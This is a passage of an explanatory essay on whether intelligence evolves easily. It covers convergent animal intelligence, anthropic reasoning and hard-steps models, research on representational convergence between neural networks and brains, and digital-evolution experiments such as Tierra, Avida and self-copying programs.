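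- in an insect, later stages feed back to earlier ones, so a signal can persist long enough to link events separated in time;
- in vertebrates and octopuses, several such loops run in parallel and influence one another;
- in humans, the brain can also reorganise its own control flow to suit a task.

At this coarse level, octopuses and vertebrates did converge, though an octopus and a mouse differ greatly in where their loops run and what they control. Barron and colleagues also explain how such changes in architecture can happen even though evolution cannot plan ahead. Selection for efficiency or robustness rearranges the wiring, and the new wiring happens to make new abilities possible. An evolutionary search in a computer could change architecture in the same way, without anyone rewarding the abilities that eventually result.

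Comb jellies may be an even more independent case. These transparent sea animals swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, and their branch of the family tree may have split from all other animals before sponges did. Sponges have no neurons, so if that order is right, either neurons evolved separately in comb jellies or sponges lost theirs. Barron and colleagues write that nervous systems "may have evolved at least twice", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

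Comb jelly nerve nets seem to lack several chemical messengers that other animals use, and in young comb jellies some neurons fuse into a continuous web instead of passing signals across gaps. If neurons did evolve twice, both lineages arrived at electrically active cells with long branches but connected them differently. The two lineages would still have shared the parts that existed before nerves did. A second origin of neurons would also not count as a separate origin of intelligence, because comb jellies show nothing like the abilities of a crow.

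### Learning without neurons

Some organisms learn without neurons. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds, contracts when disturbed, but responds less and less if the disturbance repeats harmlessly. This is habituation, one of the simplest kinds of learning. The slime mould *Physarum* also habituates. When it has to cross a bridge coated with quinine, which is bitter but harmless, it hesitates at first and crosses at normal speed after a few days. It still hesitates at other bitter substances, so it has not become less sensitive to everything.

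The slime mould's ability to find short routes is more striking, but the mechanism is simple. Solé and colleagues describe the mould's tubes with the equations of an electrical network. Fluid flows through the tubes much as current flows through resistors, and the pattern of flow minimises the total energy lost,

½ Σ (L/D) Q²

where L is a tube's length, D is how easily it conducts fluid, Q is the flow through it, and the sum runs over all the tubes. Tubes that carry more flow grow wider.

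Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the same two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. The short tube carries twice as much flow. If each tube's D then changes in proportion to its flow, the short tube carries four times as much as the long one in the next round, eight times as much in the round after that, and over a thousand times as much after nine rounds. The mould ends up with the shorter route without any part of it comparing the two.

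Solé and colleagues call the mould and its maze a case of hybrid cognition and compare it with lab-grown clumps of brain tissue. These clumps usually stay disorganised without structure around them, but they can develop layers like those of the cortex in a chip with controlled flows.

Solé and colleagues use reservoir computing to explain how such bodies can process information. In this technique, an input disturbs a complicated system, and a simple component extracts the answer from the disturbance. A touch on a slime mould changes patterns of flow and tension that spread through its body and last for a while. These patterns carry some information about the recent past, as ripples on a pond carry information about the stone that made them. Engineers use the same principle in machines, so it is a real alternative to storing memories in the connections between neurons.

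None of this comes near general intelligence. Stentor learns to ignore a stimulus, and the slime mould finds a route through a space that somebody laid out. According to Barron and colleagues, even worms with simple brains can do more than this, since they can generalise, combine information from several senses, and learn that a signal matters only in a certain context.

One reason for the gap is speed. A small molecule takes about a twentieth of a second to diffuse a hundredth of a millimetre, but about 14 hours to diffuse a centimetre, because the time grows with the square of the distance. Pumping fluid, as the slime mould does, is faster but still much slower than a nerve impulse. Barron and colleagues report that nerve nets probably evolved because larger bodies needed faster coordination. Neurons may therefore be a solution to slow signalling in wet materials, rather than a requirement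 of intelligence itself.

### What our own existence can tell us

Adding humans to the list of successes wouldn't show that intelligence evolves easily, because everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, however rarely that happens. This is called the observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare a world in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. People in both worlds would find an unbroken line of ancestors leading to themselves.

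Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers like you. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance of being in one if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

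Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the room number then exactly cancels this advantage.

| | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance after you learn it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
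| With self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The two assumptions give very different answers when applied to evolution. Under self-sampling, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of whether intelligence is common or rare, because all intelligent observers find that they evolved. Under self-indication, the world where intelligence is common becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, because it contains vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favoured rare intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not so rare.

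That is a strong conclusion to reach without any fossil evidence. Self-indication also requires us to be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we gave that idea any chance of being true beforehand. People who find this unacceptable need evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

### Why crows are better evidence than people

Traits that evolved outside our own ancestry provide such evidence. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. People did not need echolocation in order to exist, so nothing guaranteed that we would find it here. Since we do find it, the self-sampling assumption makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

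Crows, elephants and octopuses provide the same kind of evidence, because their intelligence evolved on branches that do not lead to us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the step from the earliest nervous systems to animals of that ability was probably not extremely hard. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. It may be a hard step from the level of a chimp, crow or octopus. Or the worm-like common ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible nervous system. We could not detect that luck, because observers would exist only on planets where it had occurred.

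The possibility of a lucky ancestor matters because all these animals inherited neurons. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, and so allow that their evolution could have been arbitrarily unlikely. If comb jellies evolved theirs separately, neurons would also have arisen outside our ancestry, as echolocation did, and would look much easier to evolve. The animals would still share less visible inheritances. Eyes, for example, evolved many times with very different anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. The intelligence of both octopuses and people could depend on a similar hidden inheritance.

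Similar behaviour may also come from designs that differ in how far they can be improved. Making a chess program bigger would not turn it into a general intelligence, however well it plays. An octopus's nervous system might likewise work well for an octopus but be unable to evolve into anything cleverer. If so, the ease with which it evolved is weak evidence that minds like ours evolve easily. The lack of a second human-level species also doesn't show that the last step to human intelligence is hard, since humans occupied the niche first and may have kept others out.

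Observers with brains will always find brains in their ancestry, so the selection effect also means that human neurons are no evidence that intelligence needs neurons. Fungi, plants and slime moulds have not evolved intelligence like a crow's, and this is better evidence because we could have existed even if they had. It suggests that intelligence without neurons is hard to evolve from living cells, at least on a planet where animals already occupy the niches where it would be useful.

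### The timing of human evolution

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution indicates how unlikely it was. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, so he thought it was probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have evolved earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence evolved unusually early on Earth by luck.

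In Hanson's model, the luck is in completing a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the time a planet has. He gives the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the rare successes. In one successful run, the three hardest locks each took between 15 and 19 minutes. A lock that needed a million years on average would take about as long in a successful run, because it too would have to be opened within the hour. We therefore can't infer how hard the hard steps in our past were from how long they took.

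We can roughly estimate the number of hard steps from how long humans took to evolve. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so of all planets that succeed within a habitable period T, a share (t/T)ⁿ succeed by time t. By current estimates, Earth has a little over a billion habitable years left. If humans took 4.4 billion years out of a habitable period of 5.5 billion, t/T is 0.8.

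| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that succeed as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

The timing is consistent with a handful of hard steps, but not with a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Together with the evidence from crows and octopuses, this makes it unlikely that the evolution of human thought from the first neurons involved many extremely improbable events.

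Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. Carter assumed that nothing in particular delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues argue that we appeared late because Earth's surface took a long time to become fit for complex cells, then for animals, and then for people, and that each could evolve only once the environment had changed enough.

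Mills and colleagues tabulate eight earlier proposals for the hard steps. All eight include the origin of life and of *Homo sapiens*, and six include the origin of complex cells. The main argument for choosing these events is that each seems to have happened only once, but a trait can look unique because every other lineage that evolved it has died out. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* also sets out several alternatives, but describes hard steps as attractive partly because they offer a simple explanation for why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

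If life had to wait for the planet to change, a programmer evolving intelligence in a computer can provide the right conditions from the start and skip billions of years. But if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, repeating all of Earth's evolution once would most likely produce no intelligence, and the estimates of the computation needed would be too low by an unknown and perhaps enormous factor.

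### Limits that cells have and computers lack

Crows, octopuses, comb jellies and slime moulds are all made of cells that carry their instructions in DNA, grow and repair themselves, and need a constant supply of energy. Even if neurons evolved twice, they evolved from such cells both times. The similarities among these organisms may therefore reflect the limits of living matter rather than the requirements of intelligence.

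Some of those limits are severe. A neuron sends signals by letting charged atoms cross its membrane, and the fastest impulses travel at only about 100 metres per second. A brain has to grow from a single cell, keep working throughout, and be useful enough to justify the food it uses. Software has to do none of this, and it can use designs that would be very hard to build in tissue. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so one correction during training takes effect everywhere. A brain that needs the same connection in a thousand places has to grow or learn it a thousand times.

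## Whether hard tasks force neural networks to become alike

Artificial neural networks have no DNA or metabolism, and they do not grow from a single cell. If training them on hard tasks still makes them resemble brains, the limits of living matter can't be the reason. The tasks themselves would be pushing very different systems towards one design, and an intelligence that evolved in a computer might also come to resemble a brain.

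### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a network trained on a hard task is more likely to resemble a brain than one trained on an easy task, because harder tasks have fewer solutions (the contravariance principle). Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. Monkeys and people also recognise objects in natural scenes, so a network that can do this may well do it in a similar way.

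Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. A therefore cannot have more solutions than B, and they accept that their principle is a tautology. But having fewer solutions doesn't make the solutions more alike. For example, the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3 satisfy x² ≤ 9. Only −3 and 3 satisfy x² = 9, which is the harder task by this definition, and they are the furthest apart of the seven. A hard problem might likewise have just two kinds of solution, one like a brain and the other very different.

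Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution. Even if every animal with some ability has it in the same form, other forms may have been possible but never arisen. In that case, they would not expect artificial networks to look like brains. They also expect differences wherever materials, energy use or tasks differ. Only experiments can show how tightly a particular task limits its solutions.

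In 2025, Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks from different random starting points and found that harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar but their weights more different. The principle that hard tasks make networks alike can therefore hold for how their activity unfolds but fail for their connections.

### Weak and strong alignment

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the principle into theorems about layered networks. Each layer computes

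z = Wh + b

where h is the output of the previous layer, W is the table of weights and b is a list of constants. Each unit then puts its own number in z through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at a layer if a single linear map turns A's activity into B's for every input, without losing information:

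zᴮ = Tzᴬ + a

Here T is a table of numbers and a is a list of constants. The networks are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own partner in B whose activity is the same except for its scale.

Suppose network A has two units with activities p and q, and network B has two units with activities p + q and p − q. The networks are weakly aligned, because p is half the sum of B's two activities and q is half their difference. They are not strongly aligned, because neither of B's units follows p or q alone.

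Yamins and Nayebi prove that this difference disappears when the task is hard enough. A ReLU's output bends where its input crosses zero. A's outputs therefore bend where p = 0 and where q = 0, while B's bend where p + q = 0 and where p − q = 0. The next layer forms weighted sums of these outputs, and a linear map cannot move a bend. If A and B are weakly aligned at both this layer and the next, their bends must be in the same places, so their units must match.

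The argument covers only units that matter to the task. A unit's input has to cross zero on the task's data, and the next layer has to use its output. Let m be the smallest number of such units with which a network of the given design can solve the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the total number of units in A's layer. Then

matched share of units ≥ m/d

If the task requires 80 nonlinear units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the units have a partner in the other network. If the layer has 1,000 units, only 8% are guaranteed one. The other 920 may also have partners if the network uses them, but the difficulty of the task doesn't guarantee it.

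Nobody has measured m for a large model. Yamins and Nayebi think m/d is often moderate or high, because language models keep improving as they get bigger, which suggests that the additional units are useful. That is a reasonable guess, but useful units are not always necessary, because one network may use 1,000 units for a job that another does with 80.

### Zippering

The m/d bound applies only if the networks are already weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and it doesn't explain why they would be. Thobani and colleagues found a clue in 2025 when they compared image-recognition networks trained from different random weights. The networks were close to weakly aligned just before each nonlinear step, less aligned just after it, and more aligned again at the next layer.

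Yamins and Nayebi prove that under certain conditions, two networks that are weakly aligned at one late layer are strongly aligned at all the earlier layers too. One condition is that every earlier layer is minimal, which roughly means that it has no redundant units. The proof works backwards from the late layer, one step at a time. The result has exceptions, but weights chosen at random would avoid them with probability 1. Training doesn't choose weights at random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends to produce the exceptions.

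Real networks never match perfectly, so there is also a version that allows for error. If the mismatch at the late layer is e, and each step back can multiply the error by at most L, then k steps back

matched share ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

where θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched. Suppose e is 0.01, L is 2, θ is 0.9 and each layer has 100 units. One step back, the guarantee is 99.96%. It falls to 90% after five steps and 59% after six, and after seven there is no guarantee at all. A network with dozens of layers would need a far smaller mismatch or steps that hardly amplify it. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the constants for any real architecture.

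The paper extends the results to transformers. Units match inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, but in the residual stream, the running total that passes from block to block, only weak alignment carries over. The paper suggests that this is why researchers who looked for matching units there didn't find them.

### What a capable agent has to remember

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a related theorem that does not depend on layers or even on neural networks. It is about agents that observe a series of events and then bet on what will happen next. An agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. Suppose one bet wins 80% of the time and the other wins 20%. An agent that picks the worse bet once in ten tries wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8, or 7.5%.

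Suppose an agent sees a light flash red or green, walks down a bare corridor, and then has to bet on what is behind a door. The right bet depends on the colour. If the agent's memory is in the same state after red as after green, it will bet the same way in both cases and often lose in one of them, so it has to remember the colour to keep its regret low. Nayebi proves that if two agents bring their regret close to zero on the same bets, and neither remembers more than those bets require, their memory states correspond one to one.

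This result covers many more kinds of mind than the theorems about layers, but it barely limits their structure. Two agents could hold the same information about a task in completely different machinery. For example, one could store the colour in a loop of nerve cells and the other in a single bit on a disk. The agents also don't have to share any distinction that none of the bets tests.

### How far the theorems reach

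Yamins and Nayebi write that for hard enough tasks, "convergent evolution is probably inevitable" between artificial networks and brains. That conclusion needs stronger assumptions than "inevitable" suggests. The theorems compare layered networks with one another, and m is defined only for a fixed general design. A system with no layers has no m, so the theorems cannot show that such a system is impossible or even unlikely.

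Solving the same task also doesn't guarantee that two networks' late layers will match, which zippering needs in order to start. Two networks can give every photograph the same label and still differ in how likely they rate the other labels, so their final activities need not be related by any linear map.

Evolved networks may fit the assumption of minimality especially badly. If Hanson is right that random changes mostly improve designs with plenty of spare parts, an evolved network would contain many redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that real brains are close to minimal because spare activity wastes energy, but if a program isn't penalized for idle units, there is little selection pressure to remove them.

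### Do better networks match brains better?

Researchers usually compare networks with brains by fitting a linear map from the network's activity to the brain's, as Raugel and colleagues did with their audiobook. Yamins and Nayebi collect results from vision, hearing and language in which networks that did better at their tasks also predicted brain activity better. The order of processing often matches too, as it did with the audiobook. In monkeys, early layers best predict early visual areas, and later layers best predict the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025, *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*).

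Part of this match doesn't come from learning. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with random, untrained weights often predict brain activity substantially better than chance, though usually worse than trained ones. In 2025 Linsley and colleagues also reported that recent vision models were no longer becoming better models of the brain as they got better at their tasks.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) suggests that vision models are finding their own solutions. The study compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching about 1,100 three-second videos. Several models with different architectures, training data and goals scored about equally well. With linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, and sometimes better.

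They then applied a stricter test. Activity in one person's first visual area predicts activity in all of a second person's other visual areas, some better than others, and this pattern is similar across people. A model layer that resembled the first visual area should produce the same pattern. No model matched the patterns as well as brains match one another. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had the highest overall scores on the ordinary comparison, did poorly for most areas.

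The ordinary comparison is therefore weak evidence that brains and networks work alike. Höfling and colleagues think the high scores may reflect general regularities of the visual world, which any good visual system would pick up, and that systems can then solve the task in different ways. The results also show that similar representations reveal little about architecture, since convolutional networks and transformers were both among the best predictors.

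### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on one representation, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. This representation would be a statistical model of the world that produced both the pictures and the text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

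They give three reasons to expect this. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, which is the contravariance principle again. Large networks are more likely than small ones to be able to express the best representation. And training tends to favour simple solutions, so large networks don't end up with needlessly complicated ones.

Colour shows how the idea could work. Red and orange often appear close together in pictures, and the words "red" and "orange" appear near similar words in text. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from pictures and others from language models, and both kinds of map roughly matched how people perceive colours.

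Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models generally agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 matches by chance. They leave open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with large differences.

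They also limit the claim in two ways that matter for intelligences unlike a brain. Their mathematical argument strictly holds only if pictures and text each preserve all the information about the world, and neither does. The claim also covers only systems that are good at many tasks, so specialised intelligences might not converge. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this claim that if brains share the ideal representation too, larger and more capable models should match brains better. The recent vision models are a problem for that prediction.

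### What the re-analyses left standing

Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also get higher scores, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Chance matches are more likely between two 48-layer networks, which have 2,304 pairs to compare, than between two 12-layer networks, which have 144.

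Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, then calculating the scores that chance alone would produce. They then measured the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision. After the correction, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the data, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape. It stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

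*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours are often not very near. A vision model and a language model may pick the same car as the nearest neighbour because there are few cars to choose from. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

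| Number of pictures | Agreement on ten nearest | Agreement on the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The lower scores are still thousands of times the chance level, but more than 99% of the neighbours differ. Agreement between two vision models or between two language models stayed far higher in large collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to always include the nearest 1%. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the members of each category differently.

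Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend had continued. On reasoning and knowledge tests, a line fitted to the older language models predicted the alignment of recent models less accurately than guessing their average would have. On two measures closer to ordinary language prediction, the trend partly continued.

Poor captions may explain some of this. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats each caption as a noisy measurement of a scene. Noise weakens the observed correlation between two quantities, as the psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the measurements have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about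 0.4.

But better captions close only part of the gap. In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of longer captions levelled off at 100 to 250 words. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that alignment between vision and language remains well below alignment within either one. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data itself, so they expect it to persist in larger models.

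Models that all learn from text agree much more, but not completely. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found strong agreement among language models on the overall pattern of distances between sentences, and weaker agreement on each sentence's close neighbours. This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found that networks agreed specifically on neighbours. But they used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which Koepke and colleagues consider coarse. Both results are compatible with networks sharing the broad layout of their data and differing in the details.

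### Shared data and shared design

Much of the remaining agreement could come from the networks' training data. Conwell and colleagues found in 2024 that vision models with very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and that the variety of images in their training influenced the match most consistently. Koepke and colleagues similarly think that overlapping internet data would produce broad agreement between vision and language models.

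Monkeys live among solid objects in daylight and see them through eyes much like ours, so the images that reach their brains have many of the same regularities as photographs. These shared regularities could explain the match between neural networks and monkeys without any law that covers all minds. Overlapping internet data cannot explain it, because monkeys don't learn from the internet.

The networks in these comparisons also have similar designs. In nearly all of them, people arranged the layers and trained them with gradient descent. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to imitate human thinking, and that designs suited to existing chips have an advantage. Either influence could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. According to The Transmitter, AI designs are likely to keep becoming less like the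 brain, because digital computers easily perform operations that neurons can't.

Dittrich and Kinne argue that shared data, tasks and design do not fully explain why neural networks become alike. They think both brains and networks are under pressure to describe the world briefly, and that a changing world favours descriptions that remain true. Suppose a system can recognise cows by the grass around them, which takes 200 bits to store, or by their shape, which takes 1,000. If each new setting, such as a beach or a barn, adds 50 bits of exceptions to the grass rule, shape takes less storage after more than 16 new settings. Any system with limited resources and enough variety in its experience would end up relying on shape.

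A proposed experiment could tell the explanations apart. Researchers would keep the architecture and the basic data fixed, vary the kinds of change the network experiences in training, and measure how well it matches the brain. If ordinary accuracy on the task accounts for most of the match, the simpler explanation is enough. If networks match better when their training includes the kinds of change an animal experiences, that would support the explanation based on pressure to compress.

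Even that pressure would favour brain-like representations only in an environment like the one brains evolved in, and a mind that evolved on network traffic would have a different environment.

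## How far open-ended evolution in computers has gone

The neural networks in those comparisons did not evolve. To see what evolution does without guidance, researchers have built small worlds of digital organisms. These are programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for memory or processor time. Others have tried searches that reward novelty instead of progress, or that evolve problems together with solvers. The results have often surprised the experimenters, but every system so far has stopped at something far simpler than an animal's mind.

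### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra because he thought ordinary evolutionary algorithms, with their ready-made fitness functions, were a dead end. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that programs that have to copy themselves can evolve ways of living that no programmer would think to reward.

Tierra starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copies itself. The memory has room for 60,000 instructions, and each program gets a little processor time in turn. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Random bit flips mutate the programs. A program can write only in its own block of memory, but it can read and run the code in any other program's block.

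That last rule made parasites possible. The ancestor finds its own parts by searching for marker patterns, and a single flipped bit can turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for its end. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but they can do so by running a neighbour's copying routine. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, or roughly ten generations.

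Over about a billion instructions, or 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used, the population went through an arms race. Some programs became immune to the parasites, and then a new parasite got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites then evolved that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' descendants became shorter and could reproduce only next to similar programs. Cheats, which were programs of 27 instructions, then settled between these neighbours and exploited them.

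The programs also became more efficient. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes one from the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. The ancestor needs six steps to copy one instruction, and two only keep the loop going. The evolved program did the four useful steps three times before each pair of overhead steps, so it copied three instructions in 14 steps instead of 18. Programmers call this unrolling a loop. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*.

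Ray's longest runs that favored neither large nor small programs lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. Program lengths stayed near 80 for a long time, jumped to between 400 and 800 within a million or two instructions, and remained there. The programs evolved only ways to copy themselves or exploit another program's copying, because nothing else helped them survive. Ray considered the results "far short of the Cambrian explosion", the period when most major groups of animals appeared.

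### Avida and the hardest logic function

Avida is a similar world in which programs can also gain processor time by solving problems. Lenski, who also ran the long experiment with bacteria, used it with Ofria and colleagues to study how a complicated ability evolves (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*, 2003). Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program, in which 15 instructions did the copying and the rest did nothing.

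The programs received strings of 32 bits and ran faster if they output the result of any of nine logic functions. The two simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 only where both inputs are 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

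Each population evolved for about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn a reward only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested more variants, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so a population was very unlikely to find EQU without simpler functions to build on. But no particular simpler function was necessary, and populations reached EQU by many routes. The programs that first performed it needed between 17 and 43 instructions.

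Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent in full. EQU, the hardest function, appeared at the 111th change, after a mix of helpful, neutral and harmful ones. The change just before it had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it arose.

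The biologists Nick Barton and Willem Zuidema doubt that such detours are common in nature. In *The erratic path towards complexity* (2003), they point out that Avida's mutation rate is high, and they give a formula for how often a harmful mutation meets a second one that rescues it:

rate ≈ μ₁μ₂/s

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the chances of the two mutations and s is the fitness cost of the first. In Avida, each particular change to an instruction has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness, a particular pair of mutations arises about once per 14,000 generations in a population of 3,600, which is roughly once per run. If each chance were 1 in 100 million, as in many animals, even a population of a million would take about five billion generations to produce the pair. A programmer can raise the mutation rate, which may give computers an advantage, although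 too many errors would destroy what has already evolved.

Avida also shows what could go wrong with rewarding intelligence directly, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest an engineer might do. A search that rewarded only the finished ability would face the same problem as the 50 populations that failed. Lenski and colleagues knew which simpler functions could lead to EQU, but nobody has such a list for general intelligence. The nine functions also limited what could evolve, because a program that could perform all of them could gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

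### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski's team both started with a hand-written ancestor. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started instead with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programming language has only ten instructions, so most bytes do nothing. In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and separates the two halves again. A program can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs, and there is no fitness function.

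Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. In one run traced in detail, the first copier emerged after about 2,350 rounds, but a different family of copiers later took over. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. Takeovers were about as frequent without random mutation as with it, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

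Two of the researchers later helped show that interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find a first copier. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could recognise a self-copying program before it spread. The detector runs a program next to random partners, repeats this through five rounds of copying, and checks how many bytes survive. The team then measured the average number of programs they had to test before finding the first copier.

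| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs that run and rewrite one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was six times as effective as purely random bytes at producing copiers, and a better choice of random bytes was 53 times as effective as interaction. The number 64 helps because it is the length of a program, so it lines up the start of the original with the start of the copy. Copiers need interaction to spread because they have to write over other programs. When Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could combine pieces that earlier programs had copied, copiers still appeared but no longer took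 over.

A first copier can therefore appear by luck, without any evolution. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs in another language, Lisp, by random search. The odds depend greatly on the language. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Neither version produced a copier in billions of executions. The chance of randomly generating any particular sequence of 25 bytes is about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

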